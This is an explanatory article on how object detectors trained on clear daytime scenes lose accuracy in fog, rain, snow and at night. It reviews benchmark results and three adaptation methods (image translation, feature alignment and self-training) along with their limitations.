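# Adapting object detectors to fog, rain, snow and night, before and after fielding

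## Why clear-day detectors fail in bad weather and at night

An object detector is a model that finds objects in an image and assigns each one a class, such as "car" or "person". Driver-assistance systems use detectors to spot pedestrians, and uncrewed aircraft use them to spot vehicles. Developers train a detector on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn and labelled a box around every object of interest. Most pictures in the large driving collections show clear daytime scenes, and a detector trained on them usually performs worse in rain and snow, and much worse at night. Developers could label new pictures for every kind of weather, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for methods that need few or no new labels.

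### What a detector puts out and how AP50 scores it

A detector returns a list of detections for each image. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detection across changing conditions, writes each detection as a triple of a box, a class and a confidence score. The list can contain mistakes and duplicates, and users normally set a threshold and ignore boxes that score below it.

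To score a list of predicted boxes, an evaluator first has to decide when a box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to the left scores 0.5, which just meets the common threshold.

Average precision at that threshold, or AP50, is higher when a detector scores its correct boxes above its wrong ones. Suppose the test images hold four cars and the detector returns five car boxes, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30. The first, second and fourth boxes are right. The evaluator works down the list, tracking precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall, the share of the four cars found so far. The top two boxes each find a car, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5. The third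 box is wrong and the fourth finds another car, which gives a precision of 0.75 at a recall of 0.75. The detector misses the last car, so the final 0.25 of recall adds nothing. AP50 is the area under the curve of precision against recall: 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The mean over all classes is mAP50.

AP50 depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so it can't be used to check whether detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. Averaging over classes also gives a class with 20 objects the same weight as a class with 2,000.

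### Why the accuracy goes

Training fits a detector to the contrast, texture and edges of objects in its training images. Fog scatters light and reduces contrast. Rain and snow streak the image and hide parts of objects. Darkness leaves little signal, and sensor noise and headlight glare degrade the image further. The damage compounds in the many detectors that first propose regions that might hold an object and then classify each one. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that if no proposed region covers an object, improving the classifier cannot help the model detect that object.

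The source domain is the conditions in the labelled training images, here a clear day, and the target domain is the conditions in which the detector must work, here bad weather or night. *Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) describes the two reference points by which the field measures progress. A source-only model trains on source images alone, and its score is the baseline that adaptation must beat. An oracle trains with labels from the target domain, and its score is the usual estimate of what adaptation could reach. A weak baseline exaggerates the gain from every method compared with it.

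Adaptation methods differ in the data they need and in when they run:

- *Unsupervised domain adaptation* happens before fielding. It trains on labelled source images together with unlabelled target images, so somebody must already have collected pictures of the fog or the darkness in question.
- *Source-free adaptation* starts from a finished detector and has only unlabelled target images. *Source-Free Object Detection with Detection Transformer* (2025) gives privacy and limits on data transmission as reasons why the original training data may be out of reach. The work still happens offline: these methods need the complete target set and go through it many times, as *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025) notes.
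- *Test-time adaptation* also starts from a finished detector and unlabelled images, but it adjusts the detector during use, from the images that the detector is processing.

Some test-time methods keep a little information from the source data. *CD-Buffer* (Song, Kim and Hwang, 2026), for example, computes average feature values from the training images in advance and stores them for comparison in the field. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improvements that reach the running system from those that arrive only through a separate offline process. A vehicle that only records images for retraining back at base is therefore not doing test-time adaptation.

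### Five detectors, from clear day to fog, rain, snow and night

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance detectors lose without adaptation. The researchers trained five detectors on clear daytime road scenes and ran them, unchanged, on road scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

The training pictures came from BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving videos that Yu, Chen and colleagues built to cover varied places and weather (*BDD100K*, 2018). The videos come from parts of the United States including New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Explaining What Machines See* (2025). Mahin's team kept only clear daytime frames, with 12,424 for training, 1,757 for validation and 3,563 for the clear-weather test. The bad-weather and night pictures came from ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with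 Correspondences, recorded in Switzerland with a GoPro camera. *ACDC* (2021) describes 4,006 of these pictures, split almost evenly between fog, rain, snow and night, each with a matching picture of the same scene in normal conditions.

Three of the detectors are YOLO models, which find and classify objects in a single pass. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, proposing regions and then classifying them. DETR uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models. All five trained for 100 epochs (full passes through the training data) with the same optimiser and learning rate, and learned four classes: car, bus, truck and person. The table gives each detector's clear-day score and the percentage of that score it lost in each condition.

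| Detector | Clear-day mAP50 | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 0.67 | under 1% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

YOLO11m, the best of the five detectors on clear days, lost none of its score in fog, about 24% in rain and in snow, and 54% at night, when its score fell from 0.68 to 0.32. Faster R-CNN lost a smaller share than the YOLO models in rain, snow and darkness, but YOLO11m still scored higher in every condition, so a small percentage loss is not by itself a reason to choose a detector. DETR scored only 0.28 on clear days, which suggests that the shared training recipe suited it badly, so its results are weak evidence about transformers.

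The averages hide large differences between classes, so they are misleading for anyone interested in trucks rather than cars. At night the five detectors lost 22% to 34% of their AP50 on cars, 35% to 49% on people, 77% to 88% on buses and 73% to 91% on trucks. YOLO11m's AP50 on trucks fell from 0.63 to 0.06. Part of the reason may be that the training set has about 140,000 examples of cars but only 7,424 of trucks and 2,732 of buses.

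### How much of the loss is weather

Those truck figures are based on the only 22 trucks in the night images. Each of the three YOLO models found five of them, a recall of 0.2273, and finding one more would have raised recall by about 4.5 percentage points. The fog images contain 23 buses, and the night images contain 57.

The mean weights every class equally, so these few objects affect the headline results. In fog, YOLO11m lost 10% on people, but its score on the 23 buses rose from 0.62 to 0.69, which helped produce the "no loss" in the table. Averaging only cars and people, the two classes with plenty of examples, gives YOLO11m a loss of about 5% in fog, 4% in snow, 14% in rain and 27% at night. Night is still clearly the worst condition, but the loss there is half what the four-class average suggests, and the other half depends on fewer than 80 vehicles.

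BDD100K and ACDC also differ in country, streets and camera, not only in weather. Deshmukh and colleagues list changes in class frequency, scene layout, object scale and labelling rules as separate causes of failure, and a move from American clear-day frames to Swiss bad-weather frames could involve all of these. Objects of the same class, such as buses, may also look different in the two countries. ACDC includes labels for 1,503 of its matching normal-condition pictures, so Mahin's team could have run the same detectors on Swiss roads in good weather and measured the loss from there, but they measured it from BDD100K. Their study also lists 1,661 images in its rain set, although ACDC has 1,000 rain pictures, and does not explain the difference.

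Even that control would have been imperfect. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, a Bosch study, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) found that detectors scored higher on some of ACDC's bad-weather pictures than on its clear ones. Objects in the bad-weather pictures are larger on average, and the clear and night pictures contain many more of the hard classes than the fog pictures do. A detector may therefore score well on ACDC's fog pictures simply because the scenes are easier.

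The same study suggests that adaptation could not recover all of the 54% night-time loss in the table. Shapiro and his co-authors fine-tuned a large detector, EVA-02, on clear and foggy ACDC pictures, and it scored 21.8 out of 100 at night on a stricter form of average precision. Fine-tuning on clear pictures and labelled night pictures raised that to 24.5, and using labels for all conditions raised it to 25.6. This last version scored 53.0 in fog. Even with labels for every condition, then, the detector did poorly at night, either because dark pictures hold less information or because ACDC's night scenes are harder.

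The ranking of conditions holds up elsewhere, with fog again the mildest and night the worst. Song and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, a set of clear-weather street scenes, and tested it on ACDC without adaptation. Its mAP50, again out of 100, was 16.5 in fog, 11.0 in snow, 7.8 in rain and 4.8 at night. These scores are far below those in Mahin's study, but this detector had to handle more classes and had about a quarter as many training images.

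Fog varies widely in density, however. Song's team added artificial fog of three densities to KITTI, another set of daytime road scenes. An unadapted detector scored 50.5 with visibility of 150 metres, 30.8 at 75 metres and 21.3 at 50 metres. The mild result on ACDC reflects the fog that its makers happened to drive through.

### Whether the confidence scores still mean anything

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right: of all the boxes that it scores at 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the mismatch. The evaluator sorts the boxes into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct boxes, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of boxes in it:

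ECE = Σ (boxes in bin ÷ all boxes) × |share correct − average score|

In an example with 100 boxes, 60 have scores around 0.9 and 54 of those are right, so there is no gap between score and accuracy. The other 40 have scores around 0.6 but only 20 are right, a gap of 0.1. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

Mahin and colleagues found an expected calibration error (ECE) between about 0.01 and 0.02 for all three YOLO models in every condition. Faster R-CNN's ECE rose from 0.20 on clear days to 0.28 in rain, its worst condition, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night. For those two models, the confidence score is a poor guide to whether a box is right, especially in bad weather.

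YOLO11m's ECE was lower at night (0.014) than by day (0.021), even though its accuracy fell by half. This is possible because ECE covers only the boxes that a detector returns, so the 17 trucks that YOLO11m missed in the dark do not count. Boxes with scores near zero can also lower ECE, since nearly all of them are wrong, as their scores imply. The study does not state a score below which it discarded boxes, so such boxes may have lowered the figure here. A low ECE means that the returned boxes' scores match their accuracy on average, but it is no evidence that the detector found the objects in the scene.

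### The usual benchmark is fog

Night hurt detection most in both sets of results, and real fog hurt it least. Yet researchers usually test adaptation methods on artificial fog. They train on Cityscapes, which has 2,975 training and 500 validation images from 27 cities, and adapt to Foggy Cityscapes, which consists of the same images with computed fog added. The fog comes in three densities, and *Domain Adaptive Object Detection for Autonomous Driving under Foggy Weather* (2022) follows earlier work in using only the densest. Because the streets, camera and objects stay the same, any loss is due to the fog, whereas the comparison of BDD100K with ACDC cannot isolate the effect of the conditions in this way. But Kay and colleagues criticise the field for relying on city driving and synthetic changes of this sort, and good results on computed fog do not show that a method works at night.

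Engineers have four main ways to address the problem. They can adapt the detector on unlabelled images before fielding, clean up each image before detection, let the detector adjust itself in use, or train on a broad range of conditions from the start and label a few new images. The choice is particularly important to militaries because they seldom use a detector in the same weather and light as in its training set, but most of the evidence comes from civilian roads.

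## Adapting before fielding: translated images and aligned features

*Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) sought a way to adapt a detector without labels from the new conditions, because labelling is expensive. Unlabelled footage is much cheaper. A car that saves one frame per second on a rainy evening collects 3,600 images in an hour, nearly as many as the whole of ACDC. Developers can train the detector on these images together with their labelled clear-day images, then field it as a frozen model, whose weights no longer change.

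Freezing the detector before fielding lets engineers test it on as many recorded scenes as they like, reject it if it has got worse, and know that the vehicle runs the version they tested. This kind of adaptation also need not slow the detector down. Chen's method adds parts for training only, and removing them afterwards leaves an ordinary Faster R-CNN with different weights.

Fog is hard to film on demand, and testing still needs labels, because computing AP50 at night requires ground-truth boxes for some night images.

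Image translation and feature alignment are two ways to use the unlabelled pictures. Image translation makes the labelled clear-day pictures look as if they were taken in fog or at night, and keeps their boxes. Feature alignment leaves the pictures unchanged and trains the detector to represent labelled and unlabelled pictures internally in the same way.

### Computing fog from distance

Fog is the easiest condition to add to a picture because its optics are fairly simple. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used a standard model of daytime fog to make Foggy Cityscapes. In this model the camera receives light from the object, weakened by the fog, plus light that the fog scatters towards the lens:

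I = R × t + L × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here I is the foggy pixel, R is the same pixel in clear weather and L is the airlight, the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance d, and β sets how thick the fog is. Visibility is the distance at which t drops to 0.05, or 2.996/β. Fog by definition means visibility below one kilometre.

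In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, β is about 0.02 per metre. Suppose the airlight is 200 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and a dark car has a brightness of 50. If the car is 20 metres away, t is 0.67 and its brightness in the foggy image is 50 × 0.67 + 200 × 0.33, or just under 100. At 100 metres, t is 0.135 and the car's brightness is about 180, close to that of the airlight. Fog multiplies contrast by t, so a wall beside the car with a brightness of 120 differs from it by 70 in clear weather, by 47 in fog at 20 metres and by 9 at 100 metres. Adding fog doesn't move anything in the image, so the original boxes still fit, although a box may now surround a car that is barely visible.

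The formula works without foggy footage but needs the distance of every pixel. Cityscapes has pictures from two side-by-side cameras, which software can use to estimate distance, though with many gaps and errors. Sakaridis's team filled the gaps by dividing each picture into small patches of similar colour and fitting a flat surface to each patch. *SynFog* (2024), a later synthetic fog dataset, reports that the fog in Foggy Cityscapes still has holes and sudden breaks. Developers no longer need two cameras, since a pretrained network can estimate distance from a single picture. In *UniDA3D*, Wu, Chi and colleagues (2026) rendered fog with the same formula and one of these networks.

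The model also assumes that the airlight is the same across the image, which Sakaridis and his co-authors say is generally true only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly, so the formula describes foggy nights poorly.

### Turning day into night

Night has no comparably simple formula, because the picture depends on every lamp, window and headlight in the scene. Developers instead train a network to translate day pictures into night ones. They cannot use matched pairs, since the traffic in a street is never the same at noon and at midnight, so they use unpaired training, with one collection of day pictures and another of night pictures.

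CycleGAN, a method from 2017, trains two translators, one from day to night and one from night to day. Each has a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish real pictures from translated ones, and the translator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies its output as real. With this loss alone, the day-to-night translator could return any convincing night street, whatever the input. CycleGAN therefore translates each day picture to night and back, and penalises any difference from the original. This penalty is called cycle consistency.

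More recent translators build on diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise and come pretrained on very large image collections. CycleGAN-Turbo adapts a diffusion model to translate images in a single step. InstructPix2Pix edits an image according to a written instruction.

George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, built a diffusion translator designed to preserve pedestrians. During training, a frozen vision network compares patches of the day picture with the same patches after translation. A frozen pedestrian detector also runs on the translated picture, and training penalizes the translator where the detector's output differs from the original boxes. The team translated 4,266 labelled daytime pictures from EuroCity Persons, a collection of street scenes from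 31 European cities. They then fine-tuned day-trained detectors on the translated pictures and tested them on real night scenes.

The log-average miss rate is the share of pedestrians that a detector misses, averaged over settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. Pedestron, a detector trained on daytime pictures, missed 20%. It missed 16% after fine-tuning on the translated pictures and 14% after fine-tuning on 4,000 real, labelled night pictures, so translation gave two thirds of the improvement that came from real labels. The gain was smaller with a YOLO detector, whose miss rate fell from 19% to 18% with translated pictures and to 16% with real labels.

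Part of the gain may come from the additional labelled street pictures rather than from their darkness. The day-trained detectors had not trained on these 4,266 pictures, and the comparison includes no detector fine-tuned on the same pictures without translation.

Pedestron did worse after fine-tuning on images from two other translators than with no adaptation. It missed 21% with CycleGAN-Turbo and 37% with InstructPix2Pix. However, George's team ran both translators in their default configurations, without fine-tuning them on the dataset. InstructPix2Pix also shrank the images from 1920 × 1024 pixels to 576 × 320, which leaves few pixels for a distant pedestrian. These results are better evidence that an untuned translator can harm a detector than that George's translator is the best available.

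Fine-tuning the image translator seems to matter. In *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*, Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) at Kitware, an American software company, fine-tuned CycleGAN-Turbo on real day and night pictures from their own datasets. They found it very reliable, whereas a large general-purpose image editor with handwritten prompts performed very poorly. They wanted the pictures for testing rather than training. A military evaluator may receive a detector and a test set with hardly any night scenes, and translated pictures could fill that gap. Hashemi and colleagues warn that synthetic pictures bias the evaluation if they don't closely match the real conditions. Their translator also needs some real night pictures to learn from, so it can't simulate a condition that nobody has photographed.

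### Objects that translation adds or removes

Cycle consistency does little to preserve small objects. A distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 25 tall covers about 0.01% of a 1920 × 1024 image, so losing it hardly changes the average difference between the original image and its reconstruction. George and colleagues point out that small objects can be distorted, displaced or missing after translation while their labelled boxes stay in place. If a pedestrian is no longer inside its box, the label trains the detector to report a person on empty, dark road.

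The opposite error, adding objects that were not in the original picture, is also common. Real night pictures contain many small bright lights, so a translator can add some to make its output harder for the discriminator to tell from real pictures. Li, Tan and Tan (2026), in *Bridging Day and Night*, show translated pictures with tail lights and red and green signals that were not in the originals. These added lights have no boxes, so a detector that trains on the pictures learns to treat things that look like traffic lights as background.

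Li and his co-authors measured the damage on BDD100K by training a Faster R-CNN on 36,728 day pictures together with translated versions, then testing it on 3,929 real night pictures. The scores below are average precision out of 100, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so they are lower than AP50 scores would be.

| Training pictures | All classes | Cars | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
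| Day only | 13.75 | 25.21 | 8.28 |
| Day and CycleGAN | 13.16 | 26.08 | 4.60 |
| Day and InstructPix2Pix | 10.84 | 21.76 | 3.45 |
| Day and Li's translator | 17.40 | 30.01 | 8.55 |
| Real night, labelled | 17.86 | 32.59 | 11.93 |

CycleGAN slightly improved the score on cars but nearly halved it on traffic lights, and the mean over all classes fell. Li's translator did far better. It learns from real night pictures what cars, lights and signs look like after dark, and its training penalises anything similar that appears outside the bounding boxes.

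But that method needs labelled boxes on the night pictures, and a team that has them can train on those pictures directly, which scored 17.86. Without the two penalties that depend on the night boxes, the method's score fell to 14.11, which is the more relevant figure for a developer with no night labels and only 0.36 above training on day pictures alone.

Translated images also seem to add little once real ones are available. In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025), CycleGAN images raised a YOLOv5s detector's mAP50 at night from 45.5 to 45.7 when the training set already had the largest share of real night images tested. One of the generated images had patches of green noise in the sky.

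Wu and colleagues warn that synthetic changes can distort objects and make the original boxes unsuitable as labels. They therefore treat their artificial fog, rain and night images as unlabelled and train on predictions from a copy of the detector.

### Training a detector to hide the weather

Feature alignment avoids the risk of painting false objects because it never edits a picture. Its standard form is domain-adversarial training, which Chen and colleagues brought to Faster R-CNN in 2018. Each training step uses one labelled clear picture and one unlabelled foggy picture, and goes as follows:

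1. The lower layers of the detector turn each picture into a feature map, a grid in which every cell holds a list of numbers describing one patch of the picture.
2. A small extra network, the domain classifier, predicts from each cell whether the patch comes from a clear or a foggy picture.
3. The training procedure works out how each weight should change to make these predictions more accurate, and updates the domain classifier accordingly.
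4. When the same signal passes back into the lower layers, its sign flips. This is gradient reversal. The lower layers therefore change in the direction that makes the domain classifier less accurate.
5. The ordinary detection loss on the labelled picture keeps the features useful for finding objects. Without it, the lower layers could defeat the classifier by giving every patch the same numbers.

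Chen's team applied this at two levels. Image-level alignment works on the whole feature map and deals with overall differences such as lighting and haze. Object-level alignment has its own domain classifier, which works on the features of each region that the detector proposes as a possible object. A further term penalises disagreement between the two classifiers. The total loss is

L = L_detection + 0.1 × (L_image + L_object + L_consistency)

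A Faster R-CNN trained on clear Cityscapes images and tested on the foggy version had an mAP50 of 18.8 without adaptation. Image-level alignment alone raised this to 25.7, object-level alignment alone to 26.3, and both together to 26.6. Adding the consistency term raised it to 27.6. AP50 on cars rose from 27.1 to 40.5. These gains are large, but Kay and colleagues have since found that many published gains in this field shrink when compared with a properly trained baseline.

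Most cells in a feature map show road, sky or buildings, and *Exploring Categorical Regularization for Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2020) argues that Chen's method may fail to align the regions and objects that matter most for detection. Wu and colleagues, who work on 3D object detectors, align only the features attached to each candidate object, to keep background out of the comparison.

### A bound on the error in the target domain

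Alignment has a theoretical justification in a result by Ben-David and co-authors from 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it for a model h that sorts inputs into two classes. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, it reads

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ × domain distance + λ*

The source error is easy to measure because the source images are labelled. The domain distance depends on how well a classifier can separate the two domains. In the version Chen's team uses, the distance is 2 if the best domain classifier is always right and 0 if that classifier does no better than chance. The last term, λ*, is the lowest combined error any single model could achieve on both domains. Training on labelled source images reduces the source error, and domain-adversarial training reduces the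 distance, so the target error should fall too.

The flaw is in λ*, which nobody can measure without target labels and which alignment can increase. Zhao's team gives an example in which each input is a single number. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −½ are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" classifies every input in both domains correctly. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input aligns the domains. Both sets then lie between 0 and 1, and no classifier can tell them apart. But the positives are now the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any model that is right about a source input is therefore wrong about the target input at the same point, and the two error rates always add up to 1.

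The bound is also less reliable for detectors than for classifiers. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that it doesn't directly apply to detection, because a detector returns a set of boxes, average precision depends on how all the boxes rank against each other, and alignment changes which regions the later stages receive.

### A road full by day and empty at night

Alignment can also go wrong when the mix of objects differs between the domains. Suppose that half of the regions a detector proposes on a busy daytime road contain a vehicle, but only one in ten does on the same road at night. If alignment is perfect, the features from day and night have the same distribution, so the detector must label the same share of regions as vehicles in both. If it labels half of them, it can be right by day, but at least 40% of the nighttime regions are false alarms. If it labels one in ten, at least 40%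 of the daytime regions are vehicles that it misses. For any share in between, it makes errors both by day and at night, and the two error rates still add up to at least 40%.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-class problems:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (label distance − feature distance)²

Both distances run from 0 to 1, and the inequality applies when the label distance is at least as large as the feature distance. The label distance measures how much the class mix differs between the domains, and alignment drives the feature distance towards zero. In the road example, the label distance is about 0.38, which gives a minimum combined error of only 7%. Zhao's team acknowledges that the bound is not always tight. The follow-up paper, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls methods that align features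 while minimising source error "fundamentally flawed when label distributions differ".

In practice alignment is never perfect, so the harm may be smaller. Zhao's team tested for this harm by adapting classifiers between three collections of digit images with different mixes of digits. Accuracy on the target rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training images kept improving. A developer without target labels would see only the improvement and not know when to stop. Even a small labelled target set would help.

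The usual fog benchmark cannot reveal this problem, because Foggy Cityscapes has the same mix of objects as Cityscapes. Chen's gain of almost nine points therefore comes from the case in which alignment should, in theory, work best. There is some evidence that alignment also helps in harder cases. When Chen's team adapted between Cityscapes and KITTI, which differ in camera, streets and traffic, AP50 on cars rose from 30.2 to 38.5 in one direction and from 53.5 to 64.1 in the other. However, both datasets show roads by day, and the test covered only cars. The mix could change far more between a civilian street by day and a nearly empty military road at night.

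One remedy is to align each class separately, so that the features of cars at night move towards those of cars by day, and empty road towards empty road, whatever the proportion of each class. Wu and colleagues do something close to this by keeping an average representation of each class and adjusting its updates so that common classes do not dominate. But the target images are unlabelled, so such a method has to rely on the detector's own predictions, which are least reliable for the objects it seldom finds in the dark.

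## Adapting before fielding: self-training and the loss of rare objects

In self-training, a detector learns from its own predictions on unlabelled pictures, called pseudo-labels, as if people had drawn the boxes. Like translation and alignment, self-training happens before fielding and needs no human labels from fog or darkness. Most of the best-scoring adaptation methods now use it. Its weakness is that a detector that seldom finds ambulances at night will produce few ambulance labels to learn from.

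### The teacher and the student

The usual form, Mean Teacher, keeps two copies of the detector. The teacher supplies pseudo-labels and the student learns from them. Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, describe a typical version. The student first trains for 20,000 steps on labelled clear-day pictures alone, and the teacher starts as a copy of it. After that, each step uses eight labelled source pictures and eight unlabelled target pictures, and goes as follows:

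1. The training software makes two views of each target picture. The weak view has only simple changes, such as a crop or a flip. The strong view also has blur, altered colours or blanked-out patches.
2. The teacher runs on the weak view and returns boxes with classes and scores.
3. Where several boxes cover the same object, a filter called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score.
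4. Boxes with a score above 0.8 become pseudo-labels, and the software discards the rest.
5. The student runs on the strong view, and its loss measures how far its output is from the pseudo-labels. It also runs on the source pictures, where the loss uses the human labels. The total is L = L_source + λ × L_target, with λ set to 1 here.
6. The student's weights change to reduce this loss. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

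θ_teacher ← α × θ_teacher + (1 − α) × θ_student

With α at 0.9996, each step sets the teacher's weights to 99.96% of their old values plus 0.04% of the student's, so the old values still count for half after about 1,700 steps. This running average smooths out the student's swings from one batch to the next. Lavoie's team found that the teacher detected objects much better than the student, and used it in their tests.

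The student learns something new because the teacher labels an easy view and the student has to find the same objects in a harder one.

A high threshold lets few false boxes through but loses many real objects, and a low one does the opposite. Kassem Sbeyti, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Building Blocks for Robust and Effective Semi-Supervised Real-World Object Detection*, found that the best value depends on how good the teacher is. On two driving datasets, 0.4 worked best when people had labelled 10% or 15% of the pictures, and 0.7 when they had labelled 25%. With 10% of BDD100K labelled, a threshold of 0.9 lowered average precision by about three points. They suggest using the average score of the teacher's correct detections as a minimum, which requires some labelled pictures to calculate.

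### Without the original training pictures

In the source-free version, both copies start from an already trained detector, and there is no source loss. *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* (Zhang, Xu and Agrawal, 2026) writes the remaining loss as the loss on the pseudo-labels plus any terms a particular method adds. Every label now comes from the detector itself, so no human label can correct its errors.

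Developers accept this when privacy rules or slow data links prevent them from getting the source pictures. *Source-Free Domain Adaptation for Multi-Label Image Classification* (2026) adds that satellite imagery is often licensed for a single use, that companies cannot pass on commercial datasets along with a model, and that systems in the field rarely have room for a large training set.

These are civilian reasons, but a defence user could easily have all of them at once. A contractor may sell a detector and keep the training pictures as its own property. Pictures from a classified sensor may be barred from the network on which a unit adapts its detectors. Size alone can also make the pictures impractical to send. Over a link to a forward base that carries two megabits per second, 100,000 training pictures of two megabytes each would take about nine days to send, while a detector with 40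 million parameters, at four bytes each, would take about 11 minutes.

The source-free loop can work well. In *Towards Unbiased Source-Free Object Detection via Vision Foundation Models*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a plain version to adapt a detector from Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes, raising mAP50 from 29.5 to 39.6. The oracle scored 48.7, so the loop closed about half of the gap without labels or source images.

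Self-training can also fail. Zhang's team tested four published source-free methods for adapting a detector from Cityscapes to BDD100K's daytime images. Three of the methods raised the detector's score from 26.2 to between 28.5 and 36.2, but the fourth lowered it to 21.1, even though all four had improved the same type of detector in artificial fog. In remote sensing, *VFM-Guided Semi-Supervised Detection Transformer under Source-Free Constraints for Remote Sensing Object Detection* (2025) reports that noisy pseudo-labels frequently make training collapse.

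Self-training can also collapse when it includes source pictures. When Lavoie and his co-authors ran the ordinary loop on FCOS, a single-stage detector, performance fell rapidly on both domains at every threshold they tried between 0.3 and 0.8.

### How a missed object becomes background

During training, a detector considers many regions in each picture. It should give a region that overlaps a label the class of that label, and classify the rest as background. If the teacher gives a real ambulance a score of 0.6 and the threshold removes the box, the ambulance is still in the picture. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the student can then treat that region as background, which turns the teacher's uncertainty into a negative example. Such examples train the student to ignore ambulances.

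The same thing happens to every car that the teacher misses, but ambulances can suffer more. An invented example shows one way this can happen. A set of night pictures contains 1,000 cars and 20 ambulances, and the threshold is 0.8. The detector saw many cars in training but few ambulances, so it initially gives ambulances lower confidence scores.

If the student could not tell one ambulance from another, it would minimize its loss by giving them all a score equal to the share that carry a correct label. Real detectors can partly tell them apart, so the example assumes that each round moves every score only a quarter of the way towards that share, and that the teacher then adopts the new scores.

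| Objects (invented) | Score in round 1 | Score in round 2 | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 clear cars | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 100 dim cars | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 5 clear ambulances | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 5 partly lit ambulances | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 10 dim ambulances | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

In round 1 the teacher labels 90% of the cars and half of the ambulances (ten). The detector's confidence in the dim cars then rises above the threshold, and in round 2 the teacher labels every car but only five ambulances. After that it labels no ambulances. This happens because the detector had seen so few ambulances in training that it was unsure of them at the start, not because there are few in the night pictures.

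The example leaves out the labelled source pictures, which would slow the decline because the student would keep training on correctly labelled ambulances. The source-free version doesn't use these pictures, so nothing slows the decline.

It also leaves out confusion between classes. Some ambulances will get a confident "car" label, and the student then learns the wrong class. *Closing the Confusion Loop* (2026) argues that this confusion is lopsided, and that this is a core reason source-free adaptation goes wrong. Confirmation bias, in which a model's own predictions strengthen its errors, affects boxes as well as classes. In work on marine animals, *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026) describes a student that found more objects than before but drew looser boxes around them.

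### What happens to trucks, buses and motorcycles

Lavoie and colleagues checked this on real pictures. They trained a detector on Cityscapes, adapted it to BDD100K's daytime pictures, and compared the number of pseudo-labels with confidence above 0.8 in each class with the true number of objects. Before self-training, the detector already labelled trucks, buses and motorcycles poorly. After 20,000 steps of self-training, the teacher's labels were worse. More real trucks and buses were confidently labelled "car", and more "car" labels matched no object.

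A second test shows that starting with a stronger detector does not prevent this. The team first trained a student for 5,000 steps on better labels from a much larger model, which brought its mAP50 to 43.3. They then switched to the student's own running-average teacher, and the score fell steadily. A student that kept training on the larger model's labels reached 47.8. The same self-training improved a weaker student, which had no such head start, from 32.5 to 35.3.

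Both tests involve a change of city and camera in daytime. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues removed even that change by taking labelled and unlabelled pictures from the same dataset. They trained a teacher model on 698 labelled BDD100K pictures, used it to label about 68,000 more for a student model, and did not update the teacher as the student learned. The table gives average precision out of 100, with the rarest class first.

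| Class | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Rider | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Bicycle | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Bus | 24.7 | 23.9 |
| Truck | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| Pedestrian | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Traffic light | 7.8 | 9.1 |
| Traffic sign | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Car | 35.6 | 36.6 |

Detection improved for the three most common classes and worsened for the six rarer ones. The largest loss was on pedestrians, who are fairly common, so rarity doesn't fully explain the pattern. The teacher's labels missed 64% of all objects in these pictures, so the student trained on many real objects labelled as background.

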